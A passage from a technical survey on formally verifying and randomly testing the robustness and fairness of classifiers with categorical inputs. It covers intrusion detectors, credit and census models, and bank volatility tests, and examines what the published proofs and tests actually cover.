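| Health (mortality) | 85.3 → 77.9 | 47.7 → 97.0 | 7.8 → 100 | 2.9 → 97.0 |

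In the forest trained on health data, small numeric changes left the prediction unchanged for 48% of patients, but changes in gender or age group did so for only 8%. A numeric-only check would have missed that the prediction for 92% of patients depended on one of those two features. This dependence is not necessarily a fault, since age does predict mortality and the tree that doesn't use it is seven points less accurate.

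A high fairness score can also be uninformative, because a model that gives everyone the same label scores 100%. On the German credit data, the fair tree has two leaves, so it tests only one condition. Its accuracy is 72%, compared with 71% for always predicting the more common label.

The combined column is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. Under the formula, two people are similar if only their numbers differ or only their categories differ, but according to the accompanying sentence, both can differ at once. If the experiments followed the formula, they would miss joint effects like the one that affected the second loan applicant.

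Checking the fair trees took less than a tenth of a millisecond per person, and checking the forests took at most a few milliseconds, except on the crime data, where checking numeric changes took about two seconds. Handling categories in trees takes little computation because each condition in a path concerns one feature, so a program can test whether a path is reachable by looking for a permitted value in each category separately. With ten two-valued categories, it examines 20 values per path.

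### Ten packet directions

In a neural network, each hidden neuron mixes many features, so a verifier cannot treat the categorical features separately. With m categorical features, it may have to consider all k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ combinations of values, where feature i has kᵢ possible values.

Flood, Casadio and colleagues ran into this problem in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025). Their detector is a small neural network, with about 44,000 parameters, that classifies network connections as benign or malicious. For each of the first ten packets, it reads the size, the delay since the previous packet, the direction (in or out) and the TCP flags, which are control signals such as a request to open a connection. It also reads the protocol and the time since the last connection between the same two machines.

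The researchers wrote rules for the whole input space rather than drawing boxes around recorded connections, because two attacks with the same purpose can produce very different measurements. One rule concerns nmap, a tool that scans a computer for open ports. It requires the detector to flag every connection that has packet sizes close to those of a standard scan and follows the previous connection quickly enough. The researchers wrote the rules in a language called Vehicle and used a verifier called Marabou to try to prove them.

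For comparison, they trained a detector to be locally robust at ε = 0.1 and verified it around each input point. On a dataset it had not trained on, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, was 0.58 out of 1. Detectors trained on the rules scored 0.91 and 0.95 on two such datasets. The local proofs were correct, but the boxes did not match how real traffic varies.

Some rules should hold for every combination of packet directions. Marabou has to split each packet's direction into two cases, in or out, so ten packets require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. According to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a poorly written rule can easily need more than 10,000. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests, the researchers kept only four direction patterns. These account for about 60% of the malicious training data and reduced the number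 of checks to 16. Four patterns alone would need only four checks, so other either/or conditions in the rules presumably account for the rest.

### What the cut leaves unproved

The proofs do not cover the other 1,020 direction patterns, which account for about 40% of the malicious training connections. The detector may still classify connections with these patterns correctly, but there is no guarantee. Choosing which patterns to verify by how often they occur makes sense for accidental variation, but it protects less well against an attacker, who can look for a rare pattern on purpose. An attacker can change the sequence of directions by, for instance, splitting one request into two packets.

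Flood and colleagues measured how much real traffic their rules cover. The full set of rules for denial-of-service attacks covered 99.9% of malicious training connections. The rules they could verify covered 65.6% of those connections and 82.8% of malicious test connections. For attacks that guess passwords over SSH, a remote login protocol, the verified rules covered 40.9% of malicious training connections and 57.4% of malicious test connections. The main results list each rule only as verified or not, so readers need these percentages to interpret them.

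Verifying one rule took 41 seconds on the smallest network and 19,708 seconds, or about five and a half hours, on the largest, which had 2.8 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of checks, running all 1,024 instead of 16 would take 64 times as long, or about 44 minutes on the smallest network and two weeks on the largest. A single 44-minute run is tolerable, but the researchers had to verify many times as they revised their rules.

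### Negative durations

Valid categories do not guarantee a valid input, as the program with 3.4 imports showed. If a rule for benign traffic doesn't limit a connection's duration, the verifier may return an impossible connection as a counterexample, one with a negative duration that the detector classifies as malicious.

Flood and colleagues therefore inspected each counterexample by hand. If it had an impossible packet size, delay or combination of flags, they rewrote the rule to exclude it and ran the verifier again. Some rules went through more than 40 counterexamples before Marabou could prove them, at roughly 30 seconds each.

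The risk of this procedure is that someone who rewrites a rule after every failure can also exclude real failures. The safeguard is to exclude a counterexample only if no real traffic could match it. Measuring coverage helps because a rewrite that excludes real connections lowers the share of recorded traffic that the rule covers.

Impossible feature values can also make a model look too robust. The researchers tried BARS, which estimates robustness by adding random noise to inputs, on their rule-trained detector. The noise pushed most features below 0. Once the values were clipped to the valid range of 0 to 1, the noisy inputs no longer changed the detector's answer. BARS then reported robust distances well above 1, which is more than a feature's entire range.

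In another experiment, the researchers used the verifier to search for ways to evade a detector of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. They assumed that an attacker could alter only the packets it sends, and only by delaying them, padding them or switching on flags. Delays worked best, and changing flags alone never evaded the detector. The rules let a flag feature take any value in an interval, including values that match no combination of flags. The result for flags alone still holds, because a proof over the interval also covers the valid settings inside it. In runs that mixed several kinds of change, a counterexample could contain a meaningless flag value, but the researchers counted every counterexample as realisable traffic.

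### Which verifiers accept the constraints

Flood and colleagues divide complete verifiers into three families. SMT verifiers, such as Marabou, combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. MILP verifiers solve an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Both represent constraints precisely but become slow on large networks. Branch-and-bound verifiers can handle larger networks by computing loose bounds over a region and splitting the region when the bounds are inconclusive.

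The one-hot constraints fit most naturally into MILP. The tester declares each category input to be 0 or 1 and adds one equation requiring the inputs to sum to 1. An SMT verifier can express the same constraints with either/or conditions, but this brings the difficulty that Flood and colleagues met. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, use an SMT solver to look for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, but get different decisions. Their tool can prove that no such pair exists only if the solver has an exact description of the valid inputs and the search covers every path through the network. In practice, the number of paths and the solver's running time limit such proofs.

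The leading branch-and-bound verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts only intervals for its inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines its task as proving a property over a hyper-rectangle, a box with one interval per input. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) states the same restriction but notes that output conditions can be more general linear inequalities. However often the verifier splits the interval from 0 to 1, every piece still contains fractions. The first split, for example, gives 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.

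A tester can get around the restriction by repeating the numeric-only check in a separate box for each category combination. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the VNN-COMP competition's query format lets a tester join several boxes with "or", so one query can cover three employment statuses. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor, so checking 1,024 boxes may be feasible, but the time depends on how often it must split each box.

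The newer query language, VNN-LIB 2.0, has integer types, but these seldom help because Roy and colleagues require an input's declared type to match the type the network reads, and networks for tabular data normally read floating-point numbers. The tester therefore has to use either/or conditions. A verifier may also not support a condition that the language permits. In the 2026 competition, tools fell back on the older format when they met constructs they did not recognise.

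SobolBox, another entrant, has a mode for binary inputs that tries only zeros and ones. This mode can find a valid counterexample, but it searches randomly, so it never reports a proof.

### Reducing the number of checks

Before listing combinations, a tester can run one check in which every category input ranges from 0 to 1. A proof from this check covers all valid combinations, as Argelich's proofs covered 2⁵⁰ sets of added byte pairs. The tester needs separate boxes for the combinations only if the check fails or is inconclusive.

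For local robustness, a tester can also limit how many categories change at a time. Starting from a recorded input, allowing at most one category to change requires

1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + … + (kₘ − 1) checks.

For ten packet directions, allowing at most one change requires 11 checks instead of 1,024. Allowing up to two requires 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If the numeric features can vary in every check, the proof also covers cases where a category and a number change together. This shortcut does not work for rules like those of Flood and colleagues, which apply to the whole input space and have no recorded pattern to start from.

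## Credit and census models: comparing only people in the same categories

A tester can also make a claim about the whole input space by comparing inputs, without writing rules for it. Global robustness requires any two sufficiently similar inputs to get the same class. For a credit or census model, this means comparing every possible pair of similar people, most of whom appear in no dataset. The tester must first decide which pairs count as similar.

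Local checks are a poor substitute for global ones. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2023) trained networks on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One network passed every local check around the training data, but when they compared similar people across the whole input space, they could certify it for only 66% of the category combinations.

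### Why every decision boundary breaks the rule

The simplest definition of global robustness is

for all x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues point out that only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy this. Any other network has a boundary between two classes, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. In the loan model, an employed applicant's score is 2z − 0.5, so the lender approves incomes above 0.25. Employed applicants at 0.2501 and 0.2499 get different decisions, and for any smaller ε there is a closer pair that also does.

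Comparing only people in the same categories doesn't solve the problem. If two people have the same categories but different incomes, we can get from one income to the other in steps no larger than ε. The rule doesn't allow the class to change at any step, so both people must get the same class. A model can therefore satisfy the rule only if its classifications depend on categories alone.

### Splitting the input space by category

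Khedr and Shoukry define similarity one feature at a time. Two people x and x′ are similar if

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every feature i,

where δᵢ is the tolerance for feature i. The model h must then satisfy h(x) = h(x′) for every similar pair. Setting δᵢ to 0 for categories and to a small number α for numeric features restricts the comparison to people in the same categories. Setting δᵢ to a feature's full range lets that feature change freely, and this is how they treat a sensitive attribute such as race.

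Their tool places two copies of the network side by side, one with input x and the other with input x′. An extra output is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they match. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair of people as if the pair were a single input. The tool splits the input space by category and runs the verifier on each combination, which takes a lot of computation when there are many categories, as it did with packet directions.

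Khedr and Shoukry certified 6.4% of the category combinations for an ordinary network on Adult, allowing the sensitive attribute to change and numeric features to move slightly. They then trained a network with a penalty for treating similar people differently, which raised the certified share to 100% and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.3%. The walking argument suggests that the certified network cannot use age or working hours at all if the tolerance applied to all numeric features over their full ranges. The certified percentage gives every combination equal weight, whether it describes thousands of people or none.

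A figure by Athavale and colleagues illustrates a different limitation. It shows inputs with two continuous features and one categorical feature, with a separate panel for each category, v and v′. Two green points have different classes, but one is in the v panel and the other is in the v′ panel. A verifier that checks each panel separately never compares them, so it reports no violation. In the loan model, such a pair would be two applicants with z = 0.44, one employed and approved, the other self-employed and refused.

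The figure is less accurate for *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), the other tool that Athavale and colleagues have in mind. Fairify splits any feature with a large range, whether or not it is categorical. In one example from the census data, a single piece covers ages 80 to 89 and all seven marital statuses. The splitting is meant to save time, because many neurons always output zero within a small piece, and the tool can remove them before it calls the solver.

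Like the tool of Huang and colleagues, Fairify looks for two people who differ only in a protected attribute and get different predictions. Both people fall into the same piece unless the tool splits the protected attribute itself, and the published algorithm does not exempt that attribute from splitting. If age is the protected attribute and each piece covers ten years, Fairify would never compare a 25-year-old with a 60-year-old.

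The same mistake is possible with purely numeric inputs. If a verifier cuts an income range at 0.5 and checks the halves separately, it never compares 0.49 with 0.51. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the range into slightly overlapping pieces. Categories have no such overlap, so a tester who wants to compare people across categories has to check those pairs explicitly.

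Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks and got an answer for 19 of them within 30 minutes each. All 19 were counterexamples. A solver without their method settled only one network in 30 hours. One counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Such people are possible but rare, and a global check gives them the same weight as anyone else.

### Requiring agreement only above a confidence threshold

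The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues deals with the boundary by exempting uncertain decisions. Its property is

for all x and x′: if cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Here f is the network and cond is the similarity test. The class is the one the network gives the highest probability, conf is that probability, and κ (kappa) is the threshold. The network computes the probability of class i from its output scores s₁, …, sₙ with the softmax formula, e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ). At a boundary, two classes have equal probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. A threshold above 0.5 exempts people near the boundary, but anyone whose confidence exceeds the threshold must be far enough from the boundary that no similar person gets a different class.

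The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the loan score into an approval probability. If two applicants have the same employment status and incomes within 0.1 of each other, their scores differ by at most 0.2. The decision can therefore change only for someone whose score is between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of at most 0.55, so the property holds with κ = 0.55.

The similarity condition for robustness is

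d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

For a numeric feature, d is the ordinary difference. For a categorical feature, d is 0 if the two values match and 1 otherwise. A tolerance below 1 therefore holds a category fixed, and a tolerance of 1 or more lets it change to any other value. The robustness definition allows either. Athavale and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5 for non-sensitive categories, but only in their definition of fairness.

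The threshold alone therefore does not catch the green pair. If the category's tolerance is below 1, the confidence-based check skips that pair, as the split did. In the robustness experiments on German Credit, which classifies bank customers as good or bad risks, ε ranged from 0.001 to 1.0. The paper does not give a separate tolerance for the categories.

The researchers trained four networks with up to 50 neurons each and verified them with Marabou. For German Credit, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A search for the lowest safe threshold took 45 seconds and also gave 0.75. For the Adult, law school and COMPAS (criminal defendant) datasets, they report robustness for confidence values above 0.5, proved in at most 50 seconds.

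These guarantees are weaker than they look because Adult and the law school data have two classes, and a two-class network's confidence is never below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore exempts only exact ties, and the walking argument applies again. A network that passes at this threshold must give the same answer to everyone with the same categories. The Adult network's accuracy was 77%, barely better than the 75% or so it would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

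For German Credit, Athavale and colleagues state that the network is robust at a confidence threshold of 0.75 "for all input distances". At a large enough distance, all customers with the same categories count as similar. If the network approves some of them and rejects others, its confidence cannot exceed 0.75 for any of them, because a customer above the threshold would have to get the same decision as everyone else in the group. The guarantee therefore covers nobody in that group. In the remaining groups, the numeric features never affect the decision. The researchers acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes trivially, but they did not check whether any input exceeded the threshold.

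The 2026 paper relaxes the property by requiring a confidence above κ for both people instead of one. The reasoning is that an organisation can send uncertain decisions to a human, so a change from a confident answer to an uncertain one does little harm. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, verified this version in 11 seconds for a network that recognises activities from 561 sensor readings, with ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9. It timed out after two hours on the stricter version.

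Another approach, from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ignores classes and requires a chosen output to change by at most δ when every input changes by at most ε. The loan model satisfies this for income with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, and crossing the decision boundary is not a violation. But a lender still has to turn the score into a yes or no, so similar applicants close to the cut-off can get different decisions.

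### Networks that read only zeros and ones

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Fabian Kresse, Emily Yu and colleagues keep the confidence threshold but use networks made of logic gates. Each gate combines two bits into one using one of 16 possible operations, such as AND. The wiring is random and fixed, and training selects each gate's operation.

The last layer has an equal-sized block of output bits for each class, and the model predicts the class whose block has the most ones. The confidence is the number of ones in that block divided by the number of ones in all blocks. If one class has 30 ones and the other has 10, the confidence is 0.75. This definition avoids softmax, which Marabou can only approximate.

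The network's inputs are bits, so the researchers must convert both numeric features and categories to bits. For numeric features they use thermometer encoding, which divides a feature's range into buckets and sets the bits to 1 up to the bucket that contains the value. With five bits, a mid-range income might be 11100 and a slightly lower one 11000. They use up to 20 buckets per feature, but only five for German Credit.

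To limit how far a numeric feature can differ, they require

for every k from ε to B − 1: (V[k] ⇒ V′[k − ε]) and (V′[k] ⇒ V[k − ε]).

V and V′ are the two people's bits for the same feature. Each has B bits, numbered from 0. The arrow means that if the left bit is 1, the right bit must be 1 too. If ε = 1 and V is 11100, the last 1 in V is bit 2, so bit 1 of V′ must be 1. V′ can therefore be 11000 but not 10000, which is two steps away from V.

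Epsilon is therefore a whole number of buckets. The network cannot distinguish two incomes in the same bucket, so a proof covers every difference within it. But two almost equal incomes on either side of a bucket's edge are one bucket apart, and a class boundary may lie between them, so the researchers still need the confidence threshold.

A well-formedness constraint requires each person's bits to be a valid encoding, which rules out thermometer codes such as 10100 and applies the one-hot rule to categories. For robustness, a further constraint requires both people to have identical category bits. This explicitly allows only numeric features to differ, whereas in the definition by Athavale and colleagues that restriction depends on the tolerance.

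Kresse and colleagues combine these constraints with two copies of the network and search for a counterexample, a pair of similar people who receive different classes, the first with confidence above κ. They pass the query to Kissat, a SAT solver, which decides whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If none does, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Because every variable is either true or false, a categorical feature such as employment cannot take a fractional value.

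### How much a proof covers on each dataset

The same definition covers very different amounts of variation, because the datasets differ in how many numeric features they have after preprocessing.

| Dataset | Rows | Categorical features | Numeric features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
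| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

On COMPAS, the proof of "global robustness" compares each possible defendant only with defendants who match on all seven categorical features and differ slightly in one numeric feature. It is global only in that it covers every combination of categories. On German Credit, the proof holds three quarters of the features fixed.

For each network and each ε, Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest threshold at which the property holds, to within 0.05. Such a threshold always exists, because a high enough one exempts every input, so they also checked whether any valid input reached the threshold they found. For the two-class version of Adult, none did at ε = 4 or ε = 5, so the proven guarantee applies to no valid input. With 20 buckets, an ε of 4 lets all three numeric features differ by about a fifth of their range at once. In the version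 with five income brackets, some networks had inputs that reached the threshold.

Robustness searches generally took longest at ε = 1. Larger output layers also slowed the solver considerably, since they allow more possible confidence values, but enlarging only the earlier layers added little time. The researchers could not compare speeds directly with the 2024 work by Athavale and colleagues, because their attempts to reproduce some queries took several minutes, when the reported times were under a minute.

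### Changing a category on purpose

A fairness query uses the same machinery to ask about the changes that the robustness query leaves out. For Kresse and colleagues, two people count as similar in this query if

- d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε for every non-sensitive numeric feature i
- xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every non-sensitive categorical feature j
- xₖ ≠ x′ₖ for every sensitive feature k.

For numeric features, d counts the bits that differ. With no sensitive features, the third condition disappears and the second covers all categories, which gives the robustness query. The third condition requires every sensitive feature to differ, so if a tester lists both gender and ethnicity as sensitive, the query compares only people who differ in both. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by running a separate query for each attribute.

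They set ε to 0, so only the sensitive attribute could change. Each query took under 10 seconds for one of their largest COMPAS networks, with 300 gates per layer, and for one of their smallest German Credit networks, with 50. Their search for the lowest safe threshold for gender and ethnicity finished within the eight-hour limit for every network except German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. They confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold they found.

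Athavale and colleagues report that their COMPAS network is robust for confidence values above 0.5. When they let ethnicity change, however, they found two people whom the network classified differently, one with a confidence of 0.969. They could prove fairness for ethnicity only at a threshold of 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours. For gender, they found counterexamples at every threshold. These results are compatible only if the robustness runs held ethnicity and gender fixed. A reader who saw only the robustness result would have no reason to suspect that either attribute could change a confident prediction.

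*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) changes the sensitive attribute of a person in a dataset, then lets the non-sensitive numeric features vary by up to ε while holding the other categories fixed. When only recorded gender changed, 87% to 89% of 100 people in the Adult data passed, depending on the network. For German Credit, the figure was 74% to 77%. These scores are close to the networks' accuracies, so the tool may also have counted people as failures because the network misclassified them from the start. Fewer people passed as ε increased.

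The loan model shows what each query contributes. Suppose employment status is the attribute under test, and incomes may differ by up to 0.1.

| What may differ between two applicants | Lowest safe threshold | Most confident applicant whose decision can change |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.55 | employed, z = 0.35, approved |
| Employment status only | 0.88 | unemployed, z just above 0.25, refused |
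| Both | 0.90 | unemployed, z just above 0.15, refused |

Any decision with a confidence above 0.55 appears safe if the lender runs only the income query. The status query shows that a different employment status can overturn decisions made with much higher confidence, but it does not cover errors in income. Running both gives the lender a guarantee against either change on its own.

As with the lender's second applicant, passing both queries separately does not guarantee the same decision when income and employment status change together. At a confidence threshold of 0.89, both queries pass, but the model refuses an unemployed applicant with income z = 0.16, at a confidence of 0.898, and approves an employed one with z = 0.26. Raising the unemployed applicant's income to 0.26 lowers the confidence to 0.879, which is below the threshold, so the guarantee for changes in employment status no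 longer applies.

The tester can close the gap by running the fairness query with the same ε as the robustness query, instead of ε = 0. The fairness query then covers pairs with different statuses and the robustness query covers pairs with the same status, so together they include every combination of the two changes. This raises the lender's safe threshold to 0.90. No approved applicant has a confidence above 0.82, so the guarantee covers only unemployed applicants with incomes below 0.15, all of whom the lender refuses.

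## Random-noise tests of bank and medical models

A verifier has to analyse a model's internal structure and may run out of time on a large model. Random testing avoids both problems and works on any model that returns an output. The tester makes small random changes to a recorded input, runs the model on perhaps a hundred changed versions and summarises how much the outputs vary. This suits banks and hospitals that worry more about accidental errors in their data than about an attacker, but it proves nothing about inputs the tester did not try.

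### What a sample can show

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define the quantity that many sampling tests estimate. Worst-case robustness depends on whether any counterexample exists within a given distance of the input. Probabilistic robustness is

R(x, γ) = the probability that the model classifies x + δ correctly, where δ is random noise of size at most γ.

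An input with a few rare counterexamples fails the worst-case test but may still have a probabilistic robustness of 0.999. Zhang and colleagues prefer the probabilistic measure for medical use because it allows for a small remaining risk, which they consider more realistic to manage. One network they tested classified 91% of clean tissue images correctly but had a probabilistic robustness of only 40% under motion blur.

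Sampling estimates such probabilities well. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a comparison in which a sampling method called RoMA came within 1% of the true failure probability on networks small enough for an exact count. Rare failures are harder to find. If a share r of the neighbourhood fails, N independent samples all miss the failures with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies this formula to random tests of AI-written simulators. If 0.1% of the neighbourhood fails, 100 samples have about a 90% chance of missing every failure.

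Suppose an employed loan applicant has an income of z = 0.30, and the lender refuses employed applicants at or below 0.25. If a tester adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to income, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations away, so about 0.6% of draws lead to a refusal. A test of 100 draws has a 54% chance of finding none. A numeric-only proof attempt with ε = 0.06 would always find one. The root-mean-square change in the score doesn't reveal the risk either, because it is 0.04 both for this applicant and for one with z = 0.90, who would still be approved after income errors of this size.

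Random noise is also a mild test because its effects on different features partly cancel out, as in the random trials on malware files. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d features, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest change that alters the class to have the same effect. With 20 features, the factor is about 4.5.

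*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) recommends sampling for settings where failures arise by chance, but warns that counterexamples may lie in a region that has zero probability under the tester's noise. If the noise affects only numeric features, every record with a different category lies in such a region, and drawing more samples will never reach it.

### Noise that follows the data

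Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, developed their method in the model risk department of the US bank Wells Fargo. They are mainly concerned with overfitting, where a model has learned accidental bumps in its training data and so reacts erratically to small changes. For each record i they make K perturbed copies and compute

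rPPVᵢ = √( (1/K) × Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for the original record and ŷᵢₖ the prediction for copy k. The average over all records is the model's volatility, which they call ArPPV. It compares predictions with each other and ignores the true outcome, so a model that gives everyone the same wrong answer has a volatility of zero. They also try the largest change among the K copies, but that is only the worst case in the sample.

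To perturb numeric feature j, they add

b × σⱼ × eⱼ,

where σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation and b is a percentage called the budget. The e's are normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and they have the same correlations as the features in the data. If unemployment usually falls when inflation rises, for example, the noise tends to push the two in opposite directions. Any value that leaves the feature's observed range moves back to the nearest end of it.

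Prakash R and colleagues tested three models that predict which credit-card customers will default, using records from Taiwan in 2005. Twenty of the 23 inputs are numeric, such as age, monthly bills and payments. The other three, sex, education and marital status, are categorical. With a 5% budget for the numeric features, the linear model had a volatility of 0.422 under correlated noise and 0.378 under independent noise. Bills for successive months are highly correlated, so correlated noise usually moves them in the same direction and their effects add up. These volatilities would be implausibly large for such small noise if read as shifts in default probability. They are useful mainly for comparing models, as the researchers recommend.

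Noise of the same size for everyone can be far too large for some customers. In summary statistics that Hall (2019) gives for the same data, September bills have a standard deviation of 73,636 Taiwan dollars, so a 5% budget means noise with a standard deviation of about 3,700. A quarter of customers had bills below 3,600. The adaptive version therefore sorts each feature's values into buckets and replaces σⱼ with

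σⱼ × s / min(s_max, σⱼ),

where s is the smoothed standard deviation within the customer's bucket and s_max is the largest such value. Customers in a crowded part of the range get less noise than those in the sparse tail. With this version, the linear model's volatility fell from 0.422 to 0.118.

### Ages and late payments

After adding noise, Prakash R and colleagues round whole-number features such as age, because they do not want to penalise a model for its behaviour at values that will not occur in practice. The same objection applies to adding noise to a categorical feature such as employment status, which could produce a customer who is nine-tenths employed. However, rounding removes any noise smaller than 0.5 from the whole-number features.

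Age has a standard deviation of 9.2 years in Hall's table, so a 5% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 years, and about 28% of draws change the age. The latest repayment status, coded from −2 to 8, has a standard deviation of 1.12. The same budget gives it noise with a standard deviation of 0.056, and a draw would have to be almost nine times that size to change the code. In practice this never happens, although repayment status is among the three most important inputs for two of the models. Prakash R and colleagues therefore enlarge the noise for whole-number features. The noise has to be enlarged to have any effect on repayment status, but the smallest possible step in that feature is 0.89 standard deviations, 18 times the nominal budget. A result labelled "5%" therefore combines tiny changes in bills with large changes in repayment status.

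Prakash R and colleagues treat repayment status as an ordered scale, whereas Hall describes the six monthly status columns as "really categorical". The code −1 means the customer paid on time, and 1 means a delay of one month. The description that Hall reproduces doesn't define 0, the most common value, so a step from 0 to 1 may not be comparable with a step from 1 to 2. A tester who agreed with Hall and ran a numeric-only test would hold all six columns fixed and never test one of the most influential inputs.

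### Season and temperature

Prakash R and colleagues give two reasons for normally leaving categories unchanged. Categories have no natural distance, so a tester cannot tell which changes are small. They also divide the data into coarse groups, and numeric features are often distributed differently across those groups. For example, changing the season of a 2 °C winter day to summer without changing the temperature creates a day unlike any in the data. Changing the temperature to match would mean the perturbation was no longer small.

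The second reason also applies in the other direction. Their noise preserves correlations among numeric features but not between those features and the categories, so a large budget can give a winter day a summer temperature. Small budgets largely avoid this, which is one reason to keep numeric noise small.

They make an exception when a test has to include categories, for example because most of a model's predictors are categorical. They then perturb the categories independently of the numbers, which is safe only if the two are unrelated. They consider this reasonable for the credit data, citing the low correlations. But age and marital status are probably related, since young adults are more often single.

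The simplest way to perturb a categorical feature is to shuffle it, drawing a new value according to how common each value is. PiML's *Robustness* documents such a test in a toolbox for interpretable models. The test perturbs all features unless the user selects some, and it redraws each categorical value with probability p. In its example, three categories make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and p is 0.3. About 20% of records change, because some redraws return the original value. Prakash R and colleagues object that shuffling treats a change from fog to rain like one from fog to sunshine, and that it can produce impossible combinations, such as a Sunday marked as a working day when the data contain no such day.

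### A distance between university and high school

They instead derive distances from the outcome. The distance between two values of a category is the difference between their average outcomes, here the default rates, divided by the largest such difference for that feature, so the most dissimilar pair has a distance of 1. The default rates they report give the following distances.

| Change, in either direction | Difference in default rate (points) | Distance |
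|---|---|---|
| University, high school | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| University, graduate school | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Graduate school, high school | 5.9 | 0.33 |
| Graduate school, other education | 12.0 | 0.67 |
| University, other education | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| High school, other education | 18.0 | 1.00 |
| Married, other marital status | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Married, single | 2.3 | 0.97 |
| Single, other marital status | 2.4 | 1.00 |

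Sex has only two values in the data, so their distance is 1 however little the default rates differ.

The distance between two customers is the sum of the distances between their categories on each categorical feature. For a budget b and p categorical features, a customer's categories may change to any combination that occurs in the training data and lies within a distance of b × p. The tester draws from these combinations with equal probability, however rare they are, and accepts each draw with a fixed probability. If a draw is rejected, the record stays the same. Restricting the draws to observed combinations rules out a Sunday marked as a working day, but the new categories may still not fit the customer's numeric values, because the combinations cover only the categorical features. Attack tests often use the Hamming distance instead, which counts the features that differ and treats every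 change of category as equally large.

In the main experiment b is 20% and there are three categorical features, so the limit is 0.6. A married man with a university education can have his education changed to high school or graduate school and his marital status changed to "other", but not to single, because that change alone counts as 0.97. A single customer's marital status cannot change at all, and no customer's sex can change until b reaches 33%. Saying only that the test "perturbed sex, education and marital status" would therefore suggest that it allowed more changes than it did.

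The scaling causes some of this. Default rates differ by 2.3 points between married and single people and by 3.8 points between university and graduate school, yet the distance between married and single is more than four times as large. Marital status has little effect on default, so dividing by its small largest difference inflates every distance within the feature. The limit also grows with the number of categorical features. In a dataset with ten, the same 20% budget would allow two binary features to flip at once.

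A more basic problem is that the distance between groups is calculated from the outcome the model predicts. The test favours swaps between groups with similar default rates, where an accurate model's predictions should change little on average. A large change is therefore suspicious, but the test is also easy to pass. Two groups can have equal default rates overall but very different rates among customers with large bills, for example. Prakash R and colleagues call the measure a pseudo-distance for similar reasons and would prefer one based on expert knowledge.

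### How categories changed the ranking

Prakash R and colleagues tested a linear model, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network. They made 100 perturbed copies of each test record. How the models ranked depended on which features were perturbed.

| Features perturbed | Least volatile | Middle | Most volatile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, 5% budget | linear (0.422) | network (0.499) | trees (0.521) |
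| Categorical, range of budgets | trees | linear | network |
| Both, numeric 5% and categorical 20% | linear | trees | network |

These figures are for noise of the same relative size for everyone. With adaptive noise, the models ranked in the same order in the numeric test, but the linear model and the trees were about equal in the combined test.

The trees came last in the numeric-only test. When the test also changed the categorical features, the network came last because it relied more on education, sex and marital status than the other two models. At a 20% budget, sex never changes and marital status changes only between "married" and "other", so the difference in ranking must come from education and those changes in marital status. Prakash R and colleagues chose the trees, which also predicted default best. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the trees assigned the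 higher risk to the defaulter 77.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the network and 74.5% for the linear model.

A model should react when risk changes quickly, so high volatility is not always a fault. To distinguish justified volatility from instability, Prakash R and colleagues perturbed one numeric feature at a time and looked for places where the prediction did not rise or fall steadily. The trees' predictions were jagged as the most recent bill varied, which suggests real instability. This test cannot be applied to unordered categories, because there are no values between "married" and "single" that could show whether a change in prediction is a trend or an accident of training.

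### Heart disease with 19 inputs held fixed

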